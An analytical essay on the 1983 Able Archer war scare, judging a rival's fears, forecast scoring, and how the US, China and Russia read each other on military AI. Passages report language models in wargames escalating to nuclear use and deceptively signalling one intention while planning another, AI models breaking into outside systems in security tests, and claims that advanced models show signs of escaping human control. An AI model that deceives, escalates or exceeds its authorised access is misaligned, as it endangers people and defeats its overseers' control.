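NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November 1983. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. The dates of the exercise were later disputed. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) reprints a letter that cites an Air Force report to correct a historian who had dated its start to 2 November.

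The annual exercise had new features in 1983. Participants tested a new way of sending release orders and simulated a move through several stages of alert. Some American aircrews taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) note in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* that the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe earlier that autumn, in 170 flights under radio silence. Someone who knew the plans would have seen that each of these acts was harmless.

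The National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal, according to Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). But nobody had compiled a full list of the American actions that might look threatening. The Board later found that officials could not match secret American military activity with the Soviet activity that might be a response to it. The FBI also noted that some American agencies had passed material through double agents that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack.

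When Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. The Board judged that officers like Perroots had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

### What each side's documents show

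American analysts disagreed about the Soviet alarm from the start. In December 1983 the CIA concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. Two formal intelligence estimates in 1984 also dismissed the idea that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of imminent conflict. The Board rejected the certainty of these assessments in 1990. In a study published by the agency, the CIA historian Ben Fischer also judged that those who saw real fear were closer to the truth than those who saw propaganda (Fischer, 1997). Miles, who used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries and interviews with Soviet officials, reached a very different view of the exercise itself.

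| Question | Evidence from the Board | Evidence from Miles |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced was RYAN? | The computer model reportedly started work in 1979 and produced monthly reports for the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. | In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN still lay ahead. Officials settled the list of 292 indicators only in 1986. |
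| What did Yuri Andropov, KGB chief and later Soviet leader, believe? | In May 1981 he told a KGB conference that an American first strike was possible. | In July 1981 he told the East German security chief that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". |
| What did Soviet forces do? | Units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter, suspended most flights from 4 to 10 November and kept some aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness. | The alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script reached the use of nuclear weapons. |
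| How did the leaders react? | On 11 November the defence minister warned that no enemy would catch Soviet forces unawares. | The Politburo's meetings of 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic matters. |

Miles has the stronger case on the exercise. East German officers knew its script beforehand and noted that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. East Germany also had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers say they were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order. Miles traces the claim of near-panic largely to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who worked for British intelligence. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November, but no copy has turned up. When Stanislav Petrov dismissed the false missile alarm that September, the General Staff accepted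 his judgement at once, which seems inconsistent with expecting an attack.

But Miles's evidence has weaknesses too. The KGB's archives remain closed, and what East German officers knew does not prove what Andropov, who was ill, thought. Many of the Soviet officials spoke decades later, when they had reasons to deny having panicked. The Board often inferred beliefs from military preparations, which could also have been meant as a warning to NATO. It acknowledged that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

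An East German record can support either view. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Note About the Results of Consultations with Comrade Major General Shapkin* describes talks with the KGB in August 1984 about RYAN and its list of indicators. The two services were evidently taking the search for signs of a surprise attack seriously, and nine months after the exercise they were still working out how to conduct it.

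Much of the disagreement fades when Soviet leaders' long-standing fear is considered separately from any alarm in November. There is good evidence, including secret speeches, shorter launch times for submarines and the RYAN programme, that they feared American superiority and what Washington might do with it. There is much less evidence that they expected an attack during Able Archer. Andropov's remark of July 1981 fits this reading, since he went on to say that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without a war. A government that wanted to address his fear would have had to consider the missiles as well as the exercise.

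### Acting on a doubtful reading

Governments often have to act before historians settle such questions. The Board suggested that analysts set out each main explanation and give it one weight for its likelihood and another for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 the explanations were that Soviet leaders were spreading propaganda, that factions in Moscow were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, and that the leaders really feared an attack.

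The reasoning can be put in a simple formula. Let p be the probability that the rival's fear is real, L the loss from ignoring a real fear, and C the cost of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. The precaution is worth taking when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the fear is real at only 20 per cent, the loss from ignoring a real fear (L) at 100, and the loss from needlessly keeping the president out of an exercise (C) at 5. The expected loss is then 20 from ignoring the fear and 4 from taking the precaution. The precaution would be worthwhile even if the chance were only about 5 per cent. If the proposed step is to withdraw an army, however, C may be as large as L, and the government needs to be much surer of its reading. The calculation assumes that the precaution works, and the numbers are rough guesses, but writing them down shows where officials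 disagree.

Reagan took some of the easier steps. Jones and colleagues show that, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets feared attack so much that Americans should tell them nobody intended one, "without being in any way soft on them". He and Secretary of State George Shultz discussed forming a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. In January 1984 he gave a televised speech about the two peoples' shared interest in peace, and in September he received Gromyko at the White House. He also asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing". In June 1984, after reading an intelligence summary of the Soviet preparations, he called the events "really scary".

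Reagan continued the military build-up, sending the new missiles to Europe and pressing on with missile defence, which Soviet leaders saw as a shield for a first strike. It is also unclear whether Able Archer caused the change in him. Miles points out that neither that diary entry nor Reagan's memoir mentions the exercise. Reagan had also watched a television film about nuclear war that October and written that it left him greatly depressed. The clearest change was that he began to ask what the Soviets feared and to address that fear directly.

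### Stalin in 1941 and the charge of appeasement

Critics of empathy object that explaining an aggressor's conduct soon turns into excusing it, and that excuses lead to concessions. They can cite 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, believing his grievances were limited. But they had misread him. Stalin's failure to anticipate the German invasion in 1941 shows more fully how valuable an accurate reading would have been.

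Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August 1939. By the spring of 1941, his own spies and Britain had warned him many times that Hitler was about to break it. In his interview with strategy+business, Shore explains that Stalin dismissed the warnings because he wrongly assumed that Hitler, like himself, was driven above all by power and would not risk it by invading Russia while still fighting Britain. Shore argues that Hitler's real driver was his racist ideology.

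The six steps would have pointed towards danger. Hitler himself had written in *Mein Kampf* that Germany needed land in the east and would take it from Russia. In March 1939 he had occupied the rest of the Czech lands after promising that he had no more territorial demands in Europe. This pattern break showed that his aims went beyond his stated grievances. Stalin did not get honest advice from those who followed Germany for him. His military intelligence chief, who knew that predecessors had been executed, labelled reports of a coming attack as probable disinformation. Stalin expected Hitler to make demands before attacking, so he could explain each German troop movement as pressure for a better bargain, and only an invasion could have proved him wrong.

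Stalin therefore did much of what critics of empathy fear. He kept delivering grain and oil to Germany and ordered his troops not to respond to provocation. In the formula, C was enormous, because restraint left his army exposed if Hitler was not looking for a bargain. Germany invaded on 22 June with about three million men. A correct reading of Hitler's intentions would have led Stalin to take firmer measures, such as putting his forces on alert and dispersing his aircraft.

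Shore's explanation may be a little too simple. Hitler also made a strategic argument for the invasion, telling his generals that defeating Russia would destroy Britain's last hope. Stalin was right that a war on two fronts would be dangerous for Germany, but he wrongly assumed that Hitler would see the risk in the same way.

The critics are right that analysts who set out to find fear will probably find it, and that an aggressor can feign fear. Shore, as the newsletter wiserway reports, distinguishes enemies who are aggressive by nature from those who are aggressive because of their conditions, and whose behaviour may change if the conditions do. An analyst cannot tell them apart from the first step alone, since both will describe themselves as threatened. The hypothesis that a rival is aggressive by nature needs its own written predictions, such as that the rival will take a concession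 and then ask for more.

The invasion also shaped how the Soviets watched for an American attack forty years later. The commanders of the early 1980s had lived through 1941 as young men, as Miles notes, and they were determined never to be surprised again. They responded by collecting more signs of attack. Stalin had plenty of those signs in 1941, but he misunderstood what Hitler wanted.

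## Checking whether the reading of a rival is right

After working through the six steps, an analyst has an account of what the rival fears, which may be persuasive but still wrong. The analyst can check it by imagining the situation from the rival's side, which psychologists call perspective-taking, or by asking the rival or people who know it well, which is called perspective-getting. Researchers have also begun using AI models to play the adversary. The most reliable check, though slower, is to write down predictions based on the account and later count how many were wrong.

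### Imagining a view and asking about it

Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments for *Perspective Mistaking* (2018) and found no evidence that trying to see through another person's eyes makes judgements more accurate. Each experiment compared people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes with people given no such instruction. In some, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photographed face or deciding whether someone on video was lying. In others, they predicted the tastes or opinions of a partner, a friend or someone they had just met. When the researchers described the tests to 336 people, about two-thirds predicted that perspective-taking would improve accuracy.

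Across all 25 experiments, the perspective-takers were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). Most of the individual results were too small to distinguish from chance, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm. Participants relied less on their own point of view, but this didn't make their judgments more accurate.

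The last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, added perspective-getting. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion.

| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life, as the partner would see it | 3.95 | 13.48 |
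| Asked the partner about half of the statements (two versions of the list) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked the partner about all of the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would produce about three matches, so five minutes of questions helped these couples far more than five minutes of imagination. Yet the predictors were about equally confident whichever method they had used, so an analyst's feeling of having understood a rival is poor evidence that the understanding is correct. Those who asked about only half the statements improved only on that half. However, Eyal and colleagues had deliberately chosen unrelated statements, and knowing a rival's view on one question may help more in predicting its view on a related one.

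The couples also had little reason to deceive each other, whereas a foreign ministry often has good reason to deceive a rival, and some of its officials may not know what their leaders think. Governments can still ask, but they have to compare the answers with other evidence, such as what the rival's leaders tell their own party or how they spend their defence budget. An answer deserves more weight when people with different interests give it independently. Scholars and former officials in unofficial Track 2 dialogue can sometimes say things that a serving diplomat cannot.

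Asking is especially important when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, ran a survey experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half explained why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous by rating nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people might plausibly give, and compared the guesses with randomly generated ones.

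Only the guessers who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. The others' guesses fell inside the range less often than random answers did, but their misses were closer to it than random misses were. This suggests that they were trying but had the wrong picture of the people they were imagining. Differences of party or ideology did not explain the gap between the two groups. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help significantly either, which is weak evidence against Yorke's view that emotion is central to understanding a rival.

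Many people failed at this task even though it involved no enemy, secrecy or time pressure. An American officer who regards better image analysis as harmless may therefore struggle to guess why it alarms a Chinese missile commander. Trying harder would not necessarily help, but talking to someone who shares the commander's worry might.

### When the other side is a competitor

Rivalry adds another problem, because people who imagine a competitor's thoughts tend to imagine selfish ones. Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman showed this in *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), using groups that had to share a limited resource. Participants who considered the other members' perspectives said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more. They expected the others to be greedy and acted to protect themselves. The effect was weaker when the group was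 cooperating. Eyal and colleagues add that participants in these experiments overestimated how selfish the others would be, so they were reacting partly to an imagined threat.

*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, reports the same result among students in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The students played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Perspective-taking raised the amount they sent when the game was cooperative and lowered it when the game was competitive.

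Perspective-taking can nevertheless help a negotiator find a deal. Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested this in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), in which business students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer could not pay the seller's lowest price, so a deal depended on discovering something else the seller wanted, such as a future job. Buyers told to concentrate on what the seller was thinking found such deals more often than buyers without instructions. Concentrating on the seller's feelings was less effective.

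Abbe also describes a Canadian simulation of an arms race that had similar results. Pairs in which both players were good at perspective-taking reached peaceful outcomes more often, while pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other's feelings, reached them less often. Both findings support Abbe's preference for the intellectual part of empathy. They also help to explain the apparent conflict with Epley's experiments. In the petrol-station case the two sides had a common interest to discover, whereas the members of Epley's groups were dividing up something scarce. Much of the US-China rivalry over AI looks to its participants like a contest for scarce advantage, but both countries have an interest in avoiding an accidental war. A government may get better results by asking its analysts about that shared interest first.

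In *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek came closest to testing this rivalry directly. They ran parallel survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States, using data from 2016. Respondents read about military confrontations in the South China Sea and Hawaii, and some first considered the other side's perspective. Abbe reports that people in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively, and that the Chinese had a more negative view of their rival than the Americans did.

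Perspective-taking made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after such a step, because they saw the step as a sign of weakness. The instruction gave neither group any new facts about the other, and probably just reminded them of what they already believed. According to the paper's abstract, on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, scholars have overstated how far perspective-taking eases such conflicts.

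The American result may be out of date. Abbe notes that the share of Americans who saw China as an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, and conjectures that Americans may now react more as the Chinese did, but American opinion of China has since improved somewhat. The Chinese result isn't settled either. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses survey data from both countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced the preference for escalation.

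Other attempts to reduce public suspicion have had modest results. Mark Bell and Kai Quek surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, according to another abstract on the HKU page. They prompted respondents to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the way each side's precautions frighten the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. Casler and Groves had slightly better results with cooperation on climate change and nuclear non-proliferation. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, a study of 6,292 respondents, they found that prompts to adopt another country's view raised support for agreements with China or India, but only among people with weak ties to a political party.

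### From the public to leaders

Experiments on students and survey respondents can show how ordinary reasoning goes wrong and what effect an instruction has on average. But these subjects have no intelligence reports or staff and would not be held responsible for a war, so the results cannot show how Xi Jinping reads an American military exercise, or whether an ambassador with Thompson's experience would make the same mistakes as a student.

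Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on the public, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the gap between the two. This is a reason not to dismiss experiments just because they used members of the public. In three large experiments, he and other colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, and that diverse groups did no better. In Kertzer's work on how people judge an adversary's resolve, groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when they received new information. The first assessment a group discusses may therefore matter more than any later evidence, which is a reason to have officials write down their own estimates before they meet.

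Officials also work under professional pressures that students don't face. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found a variety of opinion, but many participants perceived some "hawkflation" or groupthink. An analyst in such an office who thinks Beijing is frightened may not say so.

Power may distort a leader's view of a rival. For *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy analysed the Cold War documents in the US government's published diplomatic record, most of which officials wrote privately for each other. American officials perceived more threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong when they had a stronger sense of American power. The link is a correlation between words in documents, but those documents provide a long record of real decisions, which a student sample cannot.

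Evidence on leaders who met in person is more encouraging. In *The Psychological Logic of Peace Summits* (2017), Marcus Holmes and Keren Yarhi-Milo compared two summits at Camp David, the American presidential retreat. Egypt and Israel reached a framework for peace there in 1978, but Israeli and Palestinian leaders failed to agree in 2000. Holmes and Yarhi-Milo argue that the leaders' ability to show empathy for one another, and the mediator's ability to show empathy, helped determine the results.

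With only two summits, it is hard to separate the effect of empathy from everything else that differed. Israel could return the Sinai desert to Egypt in 1978, while the talks of 2000 had to deal with Jerusalem and the Palestinian refugees. The first summit is also a good example of perspective-getting. President Carter kept the Egyptian and Israeli leaders apart for most of it because their early meetings had gone badly, and he carried proposals between them. This let him ask each leader what they would accept instead of having to imagine it.

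### AI models as stand-ins for an adversary

Staffs have long used people to play the enemy in wargames, and a language model is cheaper and doesn't tire. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play invented countries. In each game, a single model ran all eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons.

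*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national-security experts and language models handled the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices broadly agreed, but the models were sometimes more aggressive, and their simulated discussions were unnaturally harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the models did, which is a serious defect in a model meant to stand in for a particular leader.

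Those models are now old, and later ones play with far more skill. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned at length about what the opponent believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for military targets in a limited war. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

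Real leaders have behaved differently. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and both Khrushchev and Kennedy made concessions during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Part of the difference may come from the simulation itself, since nobody dies in it and a deadline can reward a risky final move. Payne himself considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

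Even when a model plays a rival better, its imitation contains no new information from the rival. A model learns from text, and for a closed leadership that text consists largely of official statements and outsiders' writing. It lacks the private discussions that would settle the matter. If most outsiders believe that Beijing wants to dominate Asia, a model playing a Chinese general may explain that ambition in convincing military language, and an American analyst may mistake this repetition of outsiders' views for confirmation. The model is in effect imagining the rival's perspective, with the same weakness as a person who does so but much more fluently.

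Repeating the game doesn't show whether the simulated leader behaves like the real one. If the simulated leader escalates in 70 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and with 10,000 runs it shrinks to less than one. But that margin covers only how often the model escalates when given this prompt. The model's rate could still be 50 points away from the real leader's, and more runs would not narrow that gap. A different model or a reworded prompt can also change the answer. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, tested seven models in 2025 and found that they often recommended less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Nobody knows whether this difference reflects the countries themselves or the text written about them.

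A staff can still use a model to list moves it has overlooked, to argue against the favoured reading, or to search a rival's own publications in the original language. Such a search can turn up real evidence if someone reads the documents. A staff that wants to rely on a model's reading should have it forecast events from after its training data end, so that the answers aren't in that data, and score the forecasts as it would an analyst's.

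### Scoring the forecasts

Consider a rival that has begun to move its mobile missile launchers more often. Reading A holds that it fears AI will help its enemy find them. Reading B holds that it is preparing to threaten a neighbour. Before anything happens, the supporters of each reading write down the probability of three events in the next six months:

| Event | Reading A | Reading B | Outcome |
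|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's delegates ask about satellite surveillance at the next talks | 0.8 | 0.3 | Happened |
| The rival disperses its launchers when reconnaissance flights increase | 0.7 | 0.4 | Happened |
| The rival moves launchers to the neighbour's border | 0.2 | 0.6 | Did not happen |

To score a forecast, count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the probability, and square the difference. The average over all the events is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Lower is better:

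A: (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.06

B: (0.7² + 0.6² + 0.6²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.40

Reading A is doing better. Reading B has done worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time, who would score 0.25. Squaring the differences also discourages exaggeration. An analyst who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for writing 0.7, and 0.25 for writing 0.9 to sound more certain.

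Three events are a small sample. If they are independent of each other, the probability of this set of outcomes was 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45 under A and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.05 under B. Officials who thought the two readings equally likely at the start should now favour A by about nine to one. But those who had good reason to favour B by nine to one should now think the two about equally likely. The first two events may also share a cause, as the KGB's warning signs could, and would then be weaker evidence. Both readings could also be wrong, with A only closer to the truth.

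The choice of events to forecast matters more than the arithmetic of scoring. If both readings give an event a probability of 0.9, its outcome cannot show which reading is better, however important the event is. The wording must also leave no room for argument about whether the event occurred, and someone outside the dispute should decide. It helps to include a simple baseline forecast, such as that nothing will change. Philip Tetlock, who scored the political forecasts of 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that simple rules of this kind generally beat the experts.

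A forecaster can also score well on everyday events and still be wrong about the one that matters. For almost 22 months after the pact of August 1939, anyone who shared Stalin's reading of Hitler could have forecast each month that Germany would not attack, and been right. But Stalin also expected Germany to make demands, and a written forecast that they would arrive by 1 June 1941 would have failed three weeks before the invasion.

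## How the United States, China and Russia read one another on military AI

American, Chinese and Russian leaders say a lot publicly about AI and war, usually to several audiences at once. An analyst applying the six steps can start with each government's own account, then compare it with what it buys, what its experts worry about and how it behaves when something goes wrong. The evidence is fairly good for China and the United States but poor for Russia.

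### China

China describes itself as a cautious power that wants the strongest countries to show restraint. In its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. The ministry wanted people to control AI weapons and be able to suspend them at any time. It also objected to "overstretching the notion of national security", a complaint that Beijing usually directs at American limits on technology sales.

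In a UN working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) argued that states should balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense development". Qi Haotian of Peking University describes the ambition behind that phrase in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), which notes that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces and wants them to be world-class by the middle of the century. Beijing might accept this summary of its view: a stronger country is trying to keep China down, China needs AI to be safe, and it would welcome rules that also bind the stronger country.

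Qi shares the fear that AI will expose a weaker country's nuclear forces, and warns that such a country might feel it must use its weapons or lose them. Qi does not name the weaker country, but China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

Chinese writers also worry that machines could start or widen a conflict. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan added that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated both warnings eleven days later in an abridged version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently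 stood by them.

In the summer of 2026, American AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* ("When AI crosses the line"), Cao (曹, 2026) quotes Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University as saying that technical accidents of this kind are hard to tell from deliberate sabotage, and that this difficulty could lead to a confrontation.

Beijing also has a domestic reason to want human control of AI. Lonergan notes that Beijing considers AI's risks to the party and the regime as well as to international security. The phrase "must be kept under human control" in the Chinese record of the September 2026 summit probably refers to party control too, since the party insists on absolute leadership of the armed forces. A weapon that acted without orders would weaken that leadership. Beijing may therefore care more about human control than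 its vague wording suggests.

Chinese specialists have been less confident about military AI than official slogans suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts, many of whom doubted that the armed forces had the data, networks and testing methods that military AI needs. Those articles predate the present generation of models, but in 2026 Qi still listed opaque algorithms and unreliable data among the main dangers. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues examined indicate that the army is buying AI despite these doubts.

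Chinese commentators mostly assume that Washington wants to stop China's progress. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and blames those countries for the lack of cooperation on military AI. Others think the United States is careless. Zhong (钟, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), attributes one of the break-ins to an American approach that follows the market and neglects safety. Better American safety practice might satisfy Zhong, but it would do little to satisfy someone who objects to the export controls.

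### The United States

American leaders talk about AI mainly as a contest to win. President Trump said of relations with China, "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Lonergan). In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepts the risk of using AI that does not fully follow its users' intentions because it considers moving too slowly a greater risk.

The Pentagon also has rules that restrain it. According to Qi, Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The United States has also issued a political declaration calling for safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. An American official could fairly describe the policy as speed with human judgement, although "appropriate" is as open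 to interpretation as the Chinese phrase "under human control".

Americans fear that China will overtake them in AI and that they cannot see what it is doing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's charge that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, and OpenAI's warning to the government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI had a commercial interest in giving this warning, which was part of its comments on the government's plans for AI. According to Lonergan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the proposed AI incident channel as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the first and second AI powers. Bessent saw secrecy as the problem, but a Chinese official would be more likely to name the American lead.

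In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to restrict military uses of its models. Zhou (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), discusses this alongside reports that American forces had used generative AI to select targets in Iran, and sees a deep contradiction within the US government over who controls AI. A more suspicious reader in Beijing might conclude that Washington will tolerate no limits. American officials would answer that an elected government, not a supplier, should set the limits. The Pentagon would reject a company's restrictions under either reading, so whether it keeps, weakens or ignores its own restrictions in Directive 3000.09 would be better evidence of which is right.

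American officials say much less about how their own programme looks from Beijing. The third of the six steps, listing what one's own side does that frightens the other, would help. The American list would include AI-assisted targeting in Iran, export controls, the declared aim of leading in military AI and better tools for finding mobile missiles. A Chinese planner sees all of these together, even though Washington may see each as a reasonable precaution.

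### Russia

Much less is on record about Russia's views. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In 2023 he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture, and he called foreign dominance of the technology in Russia unacceptable. These remarks suggest he fears depending on foreign AI as well as fighting against it.

At the United Nations, Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In December 2024 it was one of three countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, while 166 voted for it. Moscow might agree that it does not want other countries to restrict drones while it is fighting a war full of them.

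The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 helps in judging what might alarm Moscow. Among the conditions for considering nuclear use, it lists reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border. A country that launches a large drone swarm might regard it as a conventional weapon, while Russian officers take it for the start of a strategic attack.

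None of this shows what Russian commanders think of American or Chinese AI. Russians who contradict the official account of the war in Ukraine risk prosecution, and Western scholars now have few chances to meet serving officers. Russian officials rarely criticise China's programme in public, but this is weak evidence of trust because they may only be showing courtesy to a partner. Forecasts about Russia should therefore be cautious.

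### What Track 2 dialogue can reveal

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Their published exchanges are useful because delegates from both countries respond to the same proposal, and the points each delegate adds or resists suggest what that side thinks is important.

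In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, an American delegate, divided an AI crisis into four phases: a fault or decision that starts it, the system's action, the effect, and the other state's response. She suggested three ways to choose which causes to tackle first. Governments could multiply each cause's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which it might lead to a crisis, or start with the technology closest to use.

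Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, replied that observers can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, or military software from civilian software. Sharing enough information to tell them apart might expose weaknesses or help spies. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese delegate, favoured starting with technology that is close to use while watching for surprises. But he insisted that technical rankings would achieve little without political trust, agreed red lines and restraint in an "intelligentized arms race".

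Sun said that separating nuclear from conventional delivery systems may be impractical or even counterproductive, because many missiles and bombers serve both purposes. China has such missiles, so Beijing would probably reject an American proposal to separate the two kinds of system. Sun also acknowledged that in many systems nominally under human control, the person merely gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. Sun did not say whose systems these were, but a delegate only reciting an official line would have had no reason to raise the point.

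Delegates probably do not know what Xi tells his generals or whether Chinese units follow their own rules. They write with readers at home in mind, and a Chinese scholar risks more than an American one by departing from official policy. Former American officials may not represent the views of the administration that replaced theirs. Delegates who have met for years may agree with one another more than their governments do.

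Qi writes that Track 2 talks between the two countries have had tangible effects on policy, but names none. The UN's disarmament research institute reports that it discussed confidence-building measures with the Tsinghua centre in February 2026 and drew attention to the centre's talks with Brookings (UNIDIR, 2026). The ideas are therefore reaching other diplomats, though armed forces may not have adopted them. A government could test how reliable the delegates are as a source by asking them which American systems worry Beijing most, then checking whether Chinese military tenders and exercises respond to those systems.

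### Whether China means what it says about human control

Sceptics consider the Chinese position empty. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the position paper "gibberish". China's later wording partly supports this criticism. In UN talks in 2022, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so an army would give up very little by accepting a ban on weapons with all these features.

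Chinese military tenders would show more clearly than another declaration whether Beijing means what it says about human control of weapons. If it does, tenders for autonomous weapons should require a way for the operator to halt them, and crews should practise using it. If the language is only diplomatic, the tenders will favour speed and independence from operators. Much the same evidence would test the American policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

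The party's interest in keeping command makes the Chinese commitment believable for nuclear weapons and senior headquarters. It is less believable for small drones, whatever Beijing intends, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Any army facing such jamming has a strong reason to let the drone finish the mission by itself.

### Whether calls to slow AI are meant to hold China back

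*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow the technology as an attempt to hold China back. But The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers described.

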